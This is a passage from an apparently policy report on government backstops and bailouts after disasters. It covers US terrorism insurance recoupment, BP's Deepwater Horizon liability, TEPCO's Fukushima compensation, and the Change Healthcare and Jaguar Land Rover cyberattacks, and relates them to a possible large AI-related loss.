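R = 1.4 × [min(A, M) − U]

Here A is the insured loss, up to the $100 billion cap, and U is the part that insurers bear. M is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. If the result is negative, the government does not have to collect anything. For the $60 billion attack, R is 1.4 × (58.7 − 26.4), or about $45.2 billion.

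| Insured loss | Insurers bear | Government pays at first | Surcharges it must collect | Left to policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $4.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $7.8 billion | $0 |
| $60 billion | $26.4 billion | $33.6 billion | $45.2 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $44 billion | $56 billion | $20.6 billion | $0 |
| $150 billion | $44 billion | $56 billion | $20.6 billion | $50 billion |

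After the two smaller attacks, the government would collect more than it had paid. Webel traces this to budget rules. In 2007 Congress raised the recovery rate to 133 percent, which made that year's renewal cost nothing on paper, and it later raised the rate to 140 percent. After a $100 billion loss, taxpayers would bear $35.4 billion of the cost unless the Treasury secretary chose to collect more than the law requires.

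Like the FDIC's special charge on banks, these surcharges do little to reward caution. Every business with a policy in the covered lines pays the surcharge, even if it declined terrorism coverage or its insurer never received federal money. The Treasury secretary can adjust the charge by line of insurance and between cities and rural areas, but a careful insurer's customers would still help pay for a reckless insurer's losses.

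From 2003 to 2025, insurers, not counting captives, earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism coverage. They paid the government none of this for its share of the risk. Insurers carry substantial risk themselves, but they have not yet had a large terrorism loss under the programme.

### A temporary program that Congress keeps renewing

Congress created the program to last three years, to give private insurers time to recover. It has since extended the program four times, most recently to the end of 2027. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported little apparent success in finding a private replacement.

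Lawmakers did make the terms less generous. They cut the government's share of losses above the deductible from 90 to 80 percent and raised the deductible from 7 to 20 percent of premiums. The original programme required no minimum industry loss before federal payments began.

*Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that on December 8, 2026, the House passed a bill extending the program again, to 2034, and sent it to President Trump for signature. The Senate had passed it unanimously in September. Insurers wanted an early decision because they were already negotiating policies that would run past 2027.

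Not every government thought a backstop necessary. Canada considered a program after September 11 and decided against one.

### Who buys the coverage

Among US clients of the insurance broker Marsh, 27 percent bought terrorism coverage in 2003, 49 percent in 2004 and 58 percent in 2005. The share then stayed near 60 percent for more than a decade. In Treasury data, which include many smaller businesses, 78 percent of policies included terrorism coverage in 2019. The Federal Insurance Office reports some decline since then but cannot tell whether terrorism coverage in particular has become less attractive or insurance markets have changed more generally.

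The program probably contributed to the increase in coverage, since it required insurers to offer terrorism insurance and lowered their costs. Its effect is hard to isolate because prices also fell, from more than 7 percent of a typical property premium in 2003 to around 3 percent later, and there was no similar group of American businesses without the program to compare against. Almost every insured business had terrorism coverage before September 11 because standard policies included it, so the program did not fully restore coverage to its earlier level.

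About four in ten of the 1,808 large companies that Michel-Kerjan and colleagues studied had no terrorism coverage in 2007. Some may have expected the federal government to rescue them as it had rescued the airlines, but the researchers could not test this with their data. Financial strength is another explanation, because companies better able to meet their long-term debts bought less coverage.

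### Signs of moral hazard among insurers

Spreading risk is a basic part of an insurer's job. An insurer that covers ten neighbouring skyscrapers can face claims on all of them after a single attack, but the terrorism insurance programme gives it less reason to worry about this.

Suppose an insurer with $10 billion of premiums in the covered lines has $6 billion of buildings to insure. It could insure $1 billion of buildings in each of six cities or all $6 billion in one district. Each location has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a devastating attack in a given year. If the insurer spreads the buildings out, an attack costs it $1 billion, below its $2 billion deductible, and its expected loss is $6 million a year. If it concentrates them, an attack causes $6 billion of losses, but the insurer pays only the $2 billion deductible and a fifth of the rest, or $2.8 billion. Its expected loss falls to $2.8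 million a year because the government would pay the other $3.2 billion.

Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, looked for this behavior by comparing US terrorism coverage with ordinary property coverage. The government reinsured the terrorism coverage for free but did not intervene in the property coverage. Insurers were much less diversified in terrorism than in property, which Michel-Kerjan and Raschky call "tentative evidence for moral hazard".

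An earlier analysis by Michel-Kerjan and colleagues shows how this could appear in prices. An insurer worried about concentration should charge more for a policy that is large compared with the insurer's total premiums. Insurers did so for property coverage, but the researchers found no significant effect for terrorism coverage.

The difference may also arise because the law requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage to every business customer in the covered lines, which leaves them less freedom to avoid crowded districts. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this requirement from that of free reinsurance. The earlier analysis also included only 15 insurers. Even if moral hazard explains the whole difference, the evidence is about how insurers spread their risks, and does not show that businesses guarded their buildings less carefully or that attacks became more likely.

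### Charging for the backstop in advance

Britain has a terrorism backstop that charges insurers before an attack. After bombings by the Irish Republican Army, it created Pool Re, a mutual company that reinsures terrorism risk. Insurers own Pool Re and pay it premiums, which build up a fund for claims, and the government backs the fund. The cost of the backstop is therefore part of the price of terrorism coverage from the start, whereas policyholders in the United States might pay a surcharge after an attack.

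An advance premium would discourage an insurer from concentrating its policies in one district, as in the earlier example, only if the premium rose with that concentration. Such a premium would be hard to set because attacks are so rare, a problem that recoupment avoids. The Treasury does ask insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, and some people want a similar exercise for AI.

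The main American objection to charging has been that businesses would drop their coverage. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that a 10 percent price increase reduced the amount of terrorism coverage by only about 2.4 percent. If the response stayed proportional, doubling the price would reduce coverage by about 15 percent. Large American companies were paying a third to a half as much as similar German companies for the same coverage. The estimate describes how much coverage large companies chose once they had decided to buy some, so it is a weaker guide to how many would drop coverage entirely or how small businesses would respond.

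The United States has charged for a similar backstop before. After riots in the late 1960s, insurers withdrew from many cities, and Congress offered them federal riot reinsurance for a premium. Private reinsurers eventually returned, and the program ended in 1985. The premium may have encouraged their return by leaving them room to compete, but riot losses were also smaller and easier to predict than terrorism losses.

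### Would Congress still have to improvise?

The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the terrorism insurance program, and the program has never paid a claim. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing did not cause enough losses in the covered lines of insurance to qualify. It is unknown whether officials would certify losses promptly after a large attack, or whether Congress would let the Treasury collect tens of billions of dollars from businesses soon afterwards.

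The programme would probably reduce the need for improvised aid after a conventional attack on insured buildings. Owners could claim under their policies, and workers' compensation insurance, which cannot exclude terrorism, would cover injured employees. But the programme shares only losses that insurers owe under business policies. It does not cover homes, private cars, life insurance or health insurance. Most policies outside workers' compensation also have exclusions that would probably limit payments after a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack.

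The programme would not have removed the main reason for the airline rescue either. Most of the airlines' losses came from grounded planes and frightened passengers, not damage to their own property. Standard insurance seldom covers such losses, so the airlines could ask Congress for aid again after another attack on aviation. If losses exceeded $100 billion, businesses whose insurers had stopped paying would also press for aid.

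An AI-enabled attack might not qualify. The programme can cover cyberattacks, but only those meant to coerce the public or change government policy, and criminals who shut down hospitals for ransom are not usually trying to do either. An accident caused by an AI system would not count as terrorism, however great the damage. Even if the $500 billion attack on hospitals and payment networks qualified and every loss were insured, the programme would cover no more than $100 billion. Many victims might also lack terrorism coverage, which only 56 percent of the cyber insurance market included in 2020, down from 66 percent in 2018.

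## Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

US law capped BP's liability for economic damage from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill at $75 million, but BP paid tens of billions of dollars. Japanese law set no limit on the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) liability for the Fukushima nuclear accident, yet the government has advanced almost all of the compensation. In both cases it was clear which company was responsible for the harm, as it might be after an accident with an AI model.

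### BP and the $75 million cap

On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had leased. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the responsible company strictly liable for a spill, so it owes money whether or not it was careless. The company must pay the whole cost of the cleanup. It also owes damages for losses such as a fishing crew's income, but in 2010 the cap on these damages was $75 million for an offshore well. A federal trust fund, financed largely by a tax on each barrel of oil, covers costs above the cap, up to $1 billion per spill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*.

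The trust fund was a small explicit backstop, and oil companies paid into it at the same rate however safely they drilled. Suppose the damages came to $10 billion and BP relied on the cap on its liability. BP would have paid $75 million plus the cleanup, and the fund at most $1 billion. Fishing crews, hotels and local governments would have been left with about $8.9 billion in losses and would surely have asked Congress for help.

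In June 2010 BP agreed with the White House that it would not use the cap. Under the terms, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, BP would put $20 billion into an escrow account for claims, at $5 billion a year, and set aside $20 billion of its US assets as security. An independent office would decide the claims. Its decisions would bind BP, but dissatisfied claimants could still go to court. When the first $3 billion arrived that August, PBS (2010) reported that BP could not use the account to pay penalties. In October BP confirmed in a court filing that it was waiving the cap, according to Claims Journal (2010).

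Claimants who took a final settlement gave up the right to sue BP, much as families who accepted money from the September 11 fund gave up the right to sue the airlines. Taxpayers financed the September 11 fund, but BP paid its claimants itself.

In July 2016 BP estimated that the spill would cost it $61.6 billion before tax, and it later raised the figure to more than $65 billion. The total includes a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states.

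### Why taxpayers lost so little

Federal agencies worked on the cleanup first and sought repayment afterwards. By the end of May 2011, the government had paid more than $626 million in cleanup reimbursements, according to Government Executive's *Government rapidly depleting Deepwater Horizon cleanup fund, GAO finds* (2011). BP had repaid more than $700 million by then, but that figure includes state costs, so BP may not have covered all the federal costs. Trout judges that public charity after the spill was "quite limited", but points out that the companies still relied on the government's emergency services and ready cash.

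The trust fund could spend at most $1 billion on a spill, and BP's repayments did not raise that limit. If the fund had spent $1 billion and BP had repaid $700 million, the fund would have lost only $300 million but could have paid nothing more for that spill. GAO warned in *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011) that the fund could then no longer reimburse agencies for their costs, and suggested that Congress consider applying the limit to net spending instead.

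Taxpayers lost little mainly because BP could pay. At the end of 2009 its assets exceeded its debts by about $102 billion, and it had made a profit of almost $17 billion that year. GAO described the government's financial risk as closely tied to BP and the other responsible companies. If the same well had belonged to a driller worth $2 billion, the government could not have pressured it into funding a $20 billion escrow account.

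BP also had a lot to lose by refusing. The Obama administration was pressing it publicly, and BP wanted to keep drilling in American waters and selling fuel to the American government. The cap itself was worth little to BP, because it does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke safety rules, as PBS (2010) explained in the weeks after the blowout. It also did nothing to limit fines. Under a separate law, BP faced fines of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 if it had been grossly negligent. On the government's estimate of 4.9 million barrels, the maximum was:

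4.9 million × $1,100 ≈ $5.4 billion, or 4.9 million × $4,300 ≈ $21 billion

Compared with those sums, waiving the $75 million liability cap was a cheap way for BP to look cooperative. A court might well have removed the cap anyway, since it didn't apply in cases of gross negligence, and in 2014 a federal judge did find BP grossly negligent.

Governments did bear part of the cost through the tax system. BP put the cost of the spill at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax, so lower tax bills covered about 29 percent. This was the ordinary tax treatment of business expenses, not a bailout. It probably did little to discourage caution, since companies can also deduct what they spend on safety.

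The liability cap remained in place after the disaster. Regulators raised it to about $134 million in 2014, mainly to catch up with inflation, so the outcome of another large spill would again depend on who had drilled the well.

### Unlimited liability and a rescue in Japan

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

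A 1961 law made the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident, without limit and regardless of fault. The only exemption was for exceptionally severe natural disasters, and the government decided that this did not apply to Fukushima. But the law required operators to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for each large plant. Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state covered those itself for a fee. TEPCO had collected ¥188.9 billion from this arrangement by April 2026, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*. It had received about 60 times as much in later grants.

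The 1961 law also required the government to help an operator whose liability exceeded its cover, if ministers thought this necessary and parliament approved. It did not specify the amount, price or conditions of that help. TEPCO and its lenders therefore had firmer grounds to expect help than Fannie Mae's creditors did, but they had no explicit backstop for a loss of this size.

Parliament worked out the terms after the accident. In 2011 it created a state-backed compensation fund, whose current name is the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. The money moves in four steps:

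1. The government gives the fund special bonds, which the fund can exchange for cash when it needs to. The limit is now ¥15.4 trillion.
2. TEPCO asks for money to pay victims, and the fund cashes in bonds and passes the money on as a grant.
3. The government borrows from financial institutions, for one year at a time, to provide the cash.
4. The fund pays the government back over several decades, using charges on nuclear operators and whatever it earns by selling TEPCO shares.

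Because TEPCO receives grants and not loans, it can record them as income, which stops the compensation from making it insolvent on paper.

The fund also bought TEPCO shares for ¥1 trillion in 2012, which gave it just over half of the votes. TEPCO has been under state control since. It remains a listed company, but the government must approve its business plan.

By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation, or about $78 billion at ¥150 to the dollar, and the state had advanced ¥11.5 trillion of it. These figures come from Japan's Board of Audit, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). About two-thirds of the compensation went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and the rest went to decontamination and storing contaminated soil. TEPCO announced another state grant on November 25, 2026.

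The government was paying even though, formally, TEPCO alone owed everything. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the accident, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

### Who repays, and by when

The fund had returned about ¥3.6 trillion to the government by the time of the audit, which left ¥7.9 trillion outstanding. Every nuclear operator in Japan pays a general charge, which totals ¥194.6 billion a year. TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion of that, so companies that had nothing to do with the accident pay about 65 percent.

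TEPCO also pays a special charge, which the fund sets each year according to TEPCO's results. The charge was zero for the 2022 fiscal year, when high fuel prices had pushed TEPCO into a loss. It was ¥230 billion, ¥70 billion and ¥40 billion in the next three years. The auditors asked the fund to explain why when it doesn't demand the charge.

The largest uncertainty is the value of the shares the fund holds. The government is counting on a ¥4 trillion gain from selling them, which would require an average price of ¥1,500 a share. The average market price in fiscal 2025 was ¥615, and the fund has not sold any. The auditors calculated how long it would take to recover the full ¥15.4 trillion under different assumptions.

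| TEPCO's special charge | Gain on TEPCO shares | Recovery complete in fiscal year | Total charges on TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to ¥100 billion a year, as planned | ¥4 trillion | 2050 | ¥5.1 trillion |
| Stays at ¥40 billion | ¥4 trillion | 2054 | ¥4.5 trillion |
| Rises as planned | ¥1 trillion | 2059 | ¥6.6 trillion |
| Stays at ¥40 billion | ¥1 trillion | 2065 | ¥5.6 trillion |

Even if everything goes to plan, charges on TEPCO cover only a third of the money. The second row shows that TEPCO has an odd incentive to keep paying the lower special charge. Recovery would take longer, the other operators would keep paying their general charges in the meantime, and TEPCO's own total would fall by about ¥600 billion.

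These totals exclude interest on the government's borrowing, which taxpayers pay. That interest came to only ¥50.8 billion from 2011 to 2025, because Japanese interest rates were at or near zero for most of that time. At the March 2026 average rate of 1.287 percent, it would be about ¥102 billion a year, more than double TEPCO's latest special charge. At that rate, ¥100 repaid in 25 years without interest is worth about ¥73 today. By the accounting that Lucas applied to the 2008 rescues, this would be an expensive bailout even if the fund returned the full original sum.

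The bill is also still growing. TEPCO's estimate of total compensation rose from ¥12.3 trillion in August 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion in March 2026, partly because a government panel widened the compensation for distress after evacuees won lawsuits. Dismantling the plant will cost trillions of yen more. TEPCO lost ¥454.2 billion in the year to March 2026 after booking over ¥900 billion in charges for that work, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026).

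TEPCO needs about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning, and is now seeking outside investors. *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026) reports that it may let them take a majority stake in its non-nuclear businesses. The government might receive a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, so it could keep a say in the company long after it stops being the main owner.

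### Why one company paid and the other needed a rescue

BP's pre-tax cost was about 60 percent of its net assets before the spill. A year before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO had net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion, and compensation alone is now likely to cost more than five times that. The AI developer in the earlier example has $100 billion to cover a $500 billion loss. Like TEPCO and unlike BP, it would owe more than it has, so stricter liability would change little.

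TEPCO was also harder to replace. Drivers could buy fuel from BP's competitors, but TEPCO ran the power grid for Tokyo and the surrounding region. The government had to keep the electricity on, but that did not by itself require protecting the company. Japan Airlines, for example, had entered bankruptcy in 2010 and kept flying with state support, while its shareholders lost their entire investment.

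A stronger argument against bankruptcy was that Japanese law put a power company's bondholders ahead of its accident victims, so a court dividing up TEPCO's assets might have left little for the evacuees. But the government could have compensated the evacuees directly and still made lenders take losses. Instead, it kept TEPCO solvent so that the company could pay the victims. This also protected all of TEPCO's lenders, whether or not they had looked into the safety of its plants.

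Shareholders fared worse than lenders. BP's share price fell by about half within ten weeks, and the company suspended its dividend for three quarters. TEPCO, whose shares traded above ¥2,000 before the accident, has paid no dividend since. TEPCO's shareholders did keep their shares, unlike those of Japan Airlines.

BP replaced its chief executive, Tony Hayward, within months, and TEPCO's president resigned. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes, but no individual went to prison. Japanese prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's former executives. A citizens' panel forced a trial, but the courts acquitted them. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, a Tokyo court ordered four of the former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, far more than they could afford. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

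Neither disaster is good evidence that an expected rescue causes carelessness. In 2008 TEPCO estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could reach the plant, and its managers asked for more research before building any defenses. They may have thought such a wave too unlikely to worry about. BP had no reason to expect a rescue and had plenty of money at stake, yet a judge found it grossly negligent. The prospect of paying in full evidently isn't enough to make a company careful if its managers don't believe the accident will happen.

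### Backlash as a deterrent

A company that expects a government bailout after an accident may also expect the public and regulators to punish it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 and after Fukushima, they turned against the whole nuclear industry. Trout recounts that both accidents hurt profits and slowed construction of new plants. Nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for several years after Fukushima, which also strengthened successful campaigns against nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland.

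Fear of such a backlash could restore some of the care that an expected rescue discourages. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company that fails loses its future profits as well as its current assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of failure, the company may take even more care than society would want. But if poor sales are the more likely cause, it spends less on safety than one would predict from its limited assets alone, because every dollar spent on safety brings it closer to commercial failure. A profitable company with a secure market therefore has much more to fear from a backlash than one that is spending down its cash to keep up with competitors.

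Trout argues that backlash and bailout partly exclude each other, so anyone who predicts a backlash should expect less of a bailout. This is reasonable where voters are angry enough to want the company gone, but TEPCO faced a backlash and was still bailed out. Japanese people lost trust in nuclear power but still needed compensation and electricity, so the government kept TEPCO in business while keeping the reactors off.

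Backlash is also a poorly targeted punishment because it hurts careful companies along with the one that caused the accident. Suppose an industry has four companies, and a disaster at any of them would cost each $50 billion in future profits. If one of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year, the backlash adds $50 million to its own expected yearly loss but $200 million to the industry's. A safety measure that removes the danger for $100 million a year would save the four companies money overall, but fear of the backlash alone would not persuade the risky company to buy it. After Fukushima, Japan's other nuclear operators lost the use of their reactors and then had to help pay for TEPCO's accident.

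After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies responded to this problem by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police each other. The institute inspects and grades plants. Only its members can buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspection results when it sets premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though one that depended on a regulator with the power to revoke licenses.

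The timing is less encouraging, because American operators set up the institute only after an accident had shown them what a backlash was like. Since 1975 they had been required to help cover the losses from each other's accidents, which already gave them a financial reason to watch each other's safety. Japanese operators could see what had happened to the American industry, but TEPCO still delayed its tsunami defenses.

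A backlash can also fade while the rescue is still being paid for. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a reactor at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant was running again. TEPCO, which owns the plant, has at least another 24 years of repayments to make.

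## Cyberattacks on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover

In February 2024 a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, an American company, delayed payments to hospitals and clinics across the country. In September 2025 another cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest exporters, from making cars. Neither country's government had promised to help after such an attack, but both helped within a month, mainly to support businesses that depended on the attacked company. An AI-enabled attack of moderate size could cause similar disruption.

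### Why American hospitals stopped getting paid

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, is a clearinghouse that carries bills from hospitals and doctors to health insurers. It handles 15 billion medical claims a year, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). After the cyberattack on February 21, 2024, the company shut down its systems. Hospitals and clinics kept treating patients and still owed wages, but many could not send the bills that brought in their income. Dotinga reported that an adviser at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, said many feared missing payroll.

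UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers got in through a server without multi-factor authentication, a cheap and standard precaution that requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The hospitals and clinics could not have installed it on Change's server, though some could have arranged a second clearinghouse or kept more cash.

On March 9 CMS offered providers early payment for future work. It would recover the money by automatically deducting it from their later claims, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2024). Each payment was based on 30 days of the provider's usual Medicare income, so a hospital that normally received $12 million a year could get about $1 million.

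CMS advanced $2.555 billion to more than 4,200 hospitals and similar providers, and $717 million to doctors and medical suppliers. By mid-June it had recovered over 96 percent of the total, according to the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *CMS Preparing to Close Program that Addressed Medicare Funding Issues* (2024). Recipients still owed at most about $131 million. The program closed on July 12.

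The advances cost the public something because CMS initially charged no interest. If the average dollar was outstanding for three months and the government was borrowing at 5 percent, the cost was about $41 million, a little over 1 percent of the amount advanced. Defaults were unlikely because Medicare would soon owe most of these providers more than they had borrowed. The government owed small businesses no comparable payments in 2020, and it forgave most of their loans.

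The formula was quick to apply but took no account of how much each hospital had lost. A hospital that sent all its bills through Change and one that sent a tenth of them could receive the same advance if their Medicare income was the same. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that CMS overpaid many hospitals while hundreds with significant losses received nothing, according to HealthLeaders. The overpayments did limited harm because hospitals had to return the money, but receiving nothing was more serious for a hospital that could not borrow elsewhere.

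By July 2024, UnitedHealth had provided over $9 billion in advances and interest-free loans, nearly three times as much as the government had provided through CMS. Like BP after the Deepwater Horizon spill, it could afford to pay for much of the disruption it had failed to prevent. But recipients had to repay the money, so it did not compensate them for their losses. In 2025 some medical practices complained that UnitedHealth was demanding repayment before they had recovered, and a few went to court.

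The public advances probably created little moral hazard. They covered only a month of Medicare income, and the recipients had to pay them back, so a hospital still had good reason to prepare for another outage. Federal loans to flooded American households did not systematically reduce their insurance coverage either. UnitedHealth benefited indirectly, because the advances limited the losses for which its customers might sue, but the attack still cost it billions of dollars.

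### The shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems after attackers broke into them in late August 2025. Production stopped worldwide, including at its British plants in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton, and did not begin to restart until October 8. Dealers lost access to some systems, and suppliers had orders canceled or delayed and did not know when new ones would come.

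The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British organization that classifies cyber events, estimated that the attack on JLR cost the UK economy £1.9 billion (with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organizations. Most of the loss came from lost car and parts production, so the estimate depends heavily on how fast JLR recovered. The Centre judged it the most economically damaging cyber event yet in the UK, but rated it only 3 on a five-point scale.

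JLR recorded £196 million of direct costs from the attack in the quarter to September, excluding lost profits on the cars it failed to make. It lost £559 million after tax that quarter, compared with a profit of £283 million a year earlier, though the attack was not the only cause.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) reportedly had no cyber insurance. Insurance Times relayed a report, based on three senior people in the cyber insurance market, that JLR had "failed to finalise" a policy through the broker Lockton before the attack. JLR declined to comment. A source told the Financial Times that JLR was still in talks with Lockton when the attack happened, according to TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover facing costs of "millions per week" following cyberattack* (2025). If these accounts are right, JLR wanted insurance but did not get it in time, which is different from deciding to rely on the government.

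Even a generous cyber insurance policy for JLR would have left its suppliers exposed, since it would have replaced some of JLR's lost income but not that of a small company that made door handles for its cars. A supplier's own cyber policy would not usually have helped either, because such policies mostly cover attacks on the policyholder or on companies that provide services to it, not attacks on its customers.

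### A loan guarantee outside the normal rules

JLR asked UK Export Finance, a government agency that guarantees bank loans to exporters, to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion over five years. The agency had previously guaranteed 80 percent of a £625 million loan to JLR for developing electric cars.

Tim Reid, the chief executive of UK Export Finance, replied to ministers on September 25. He wrote that the overall risk was acceptable and the premium the agency would receive was adequate, but that the loan fell outside its normal underwriting criteria because it would concentrate too much of the agency's money in one company at an uncertain time. He would go ahead only on a written instruction (UK Export Finance, 2025).

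Business Secretary Peter Kyle gave the instruction the next day. *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)* (Kyle, 2025) gives the supply chain as the main reason. JLR employed 34,000 people in the UK, but its suppliers employed about 120,000, and many of those companies could not survive without its business. The government announced the guarantee on September 28. Parliament did not get the usual 14 sitting days to consider it, as junior minister Chris McDonald later acknowledged with regret in *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability* (McDonald, 2025).

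Commercial banks, not the government, agreed to lend JLR the money, and they kept £300 million of the risk, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), a summary of Kyle's answers to a parliamentary committee. If JLR borrowed the full £1.5 billion and repaid none of it, the banks would lose £300 million and the government £1.2 billion. This gave the banks a reason to check that JLR was likely to repay.

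JLR alone decides whether and when to borrow, and it had not drawn any of the loan by June 30, 2026, according to JLR (2026). It also had other money when the government stepped in. According to JLR (2025), it had signed a £2 billion bridge facility, a short-term loan agreement, on September 22, 2025, and it ended that month with £3 billion in cash. JLR may therefore not have needed the guarantee to survive, although ministers could not know how long the factories would stay shut.

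An unused guarantee can still be valuable, as the Federal Reserve's promise to buy new corporate bonds probably was in 2020. JLR's cash had fallen to £1.7 billion by June 2026, and the unused loan made up about a quarter of the £5.9 billion it could draw on. Other lenders and suppliers may have found the loan reassuring, but no one can observe what they would have done without it.

Kyle insisted that the guarantee was "neither a grant nor a subsidy". Under the test Lucas applied to the 2008 rescues, Kyle is right if the premium covered the full value of the risk. Reid thought the premium was adequate, but a private guarantor might have charged more for such a large exposure to one company. The premium also came too late to encourage good security, since it paid for the risk that JLR would fail to repay after the attack. An insurer could have charged JLR for weak defenses before the attack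 or insisted on better ones.

### Would other companies now skip insurance?

The guarantee was the first known case of the British government giving a company financial help because of a cyberattack, according to Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production*. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense and security think tank, warned that companies might now see no need to buy cyber insurance or invest in security, calling this "the real moral hazard issue" in remarks to the Financial Times reproduced in RUSI's *'Moral hazard' warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025). Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, later questioned whether the government should have given the guarantee at all, according to Beauceron Security's *Are nations ready to be the cybersecurity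 insurers of last resort?*.

The guarantee cannot explain why JLR was reportedly uninsured, since no British company had received such help before. Other companies would find a guaranteed loan a poor substitute for insurance. If an attack costs a manufacturer £500 million, an insurer that covers the whole loss pays it £500 million, while a guarantee lets it borrow the same amount, which it must repay with interest. Under a guarantee, the manufacturer's owners still bear the loss, so they still have a reason to prevent attacks.

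MacColl's warning is more convincing for companies that mainly fear running out of cash. A large manufacturer with many suppliers might now reasonably expect the government to keep credit available after an attack, and so hold less cash or arrange smaller credit lines. It would also have less reason to worry about its suppliers, because the government intervenes when they might collapse. No study has yet measured whether British companies responded in either way. A small company that doesn't support thousands of jobs has little reason to expect the same treatment.

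The government could also have asked more of JLR's owner, the Indian group Tata. Tata's shareholders gain if British taxpayers share the risk of a loan that Tata might otherwise have supported. UnitedHealth, by contrast, provided most of the emergency lending after the attack on its subsidiary, Change Healthcare.

### Did the help reach the suppliers?

Kyle argued that losing the supply chain would cost the economy far more than the guarantee put at risk. Helping each supplier separately would have meant long checks on thousands of companies, many of which might not have met UK Export Finance's credit standards. JLR already knew and paid its direct suppliers, but the government did not tell it which of them should get the money, because the agency did not know the supply chain well enough.

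The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee was not satisfied, and its chair, Liam Byrne, asked how ministers would know whether support was reaching the suppliers' own suppliers, and why they had not used the state-owned British Business Bank to help those companies directly. Kyle replied that a guarantee for JLR was the fastest option and promised to monitor the supply chain, but did not say specifically how he would ensure that money reached the lower tiers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025).

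JLR did not draw the loan, so none of the guaranteed money reached a supplier. But JLR set up its own scheme to pay some suppliers early, and the guarantee may have made it more willing to spend its cash that way. CMS had an easier job because it already paid American hospitals regularly and could send each one an advance. Officials in both countries used existing payment channels, which made the help fast but left out some of the businesses that most needed it.

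Loans also suited the American hospitals better than the British suppliers. Insurers still owed the hospitals for treatment already given, so a loan only had to last until those payments arrived. A British parts maker that lost five weeks of orders might never recover all of that income, so it would have no extra money to repay a loan. Loans would be even less adequate after an attack that caused large permanent losses, and governments would face more pressure to give grants.

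### Official work on a cyber backstop

The United States began studying a public backstop for cyber insurance before either attack. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency assess whether catastrophic attacks called for a federal insurance response. The Biden administration included the question in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, and Treasury officials discussed it with insurers at conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had not published a program design when the administration left office in January 2025. The closest existing program is the terrorism insurance program, which excludes ordinary criminal attacks.

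The British government has been clearer. In October 2025, Treasury minister Lucy Rigby said in *Pool Re* (Rigby, 2025) that the government had no plans to extend the country's terrorism reinsurer to further cyber risks. In April 2026, after the government had improvised the JLR guarantee, she ruled out a separate pooled scheme for the time being, saying in *Cybercrime* (Rigby, 2026) that insurers already offer cyber coverage widely and businesses should shop around for it.

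That is a reasonable answer for ordinary attacks, because most of the cyber insurance market has not pulled back from the risk. Britain and the United States created their terrorism backstops after insurers or reinsurers had done so. The answer is less convincing for the worst attacks. Reinsurance News reports that a House of Commons committee, which wants state reinsurance to cover more cyber risk, pointed out that some insurers now exclude government-led attacks with effects like those of war.

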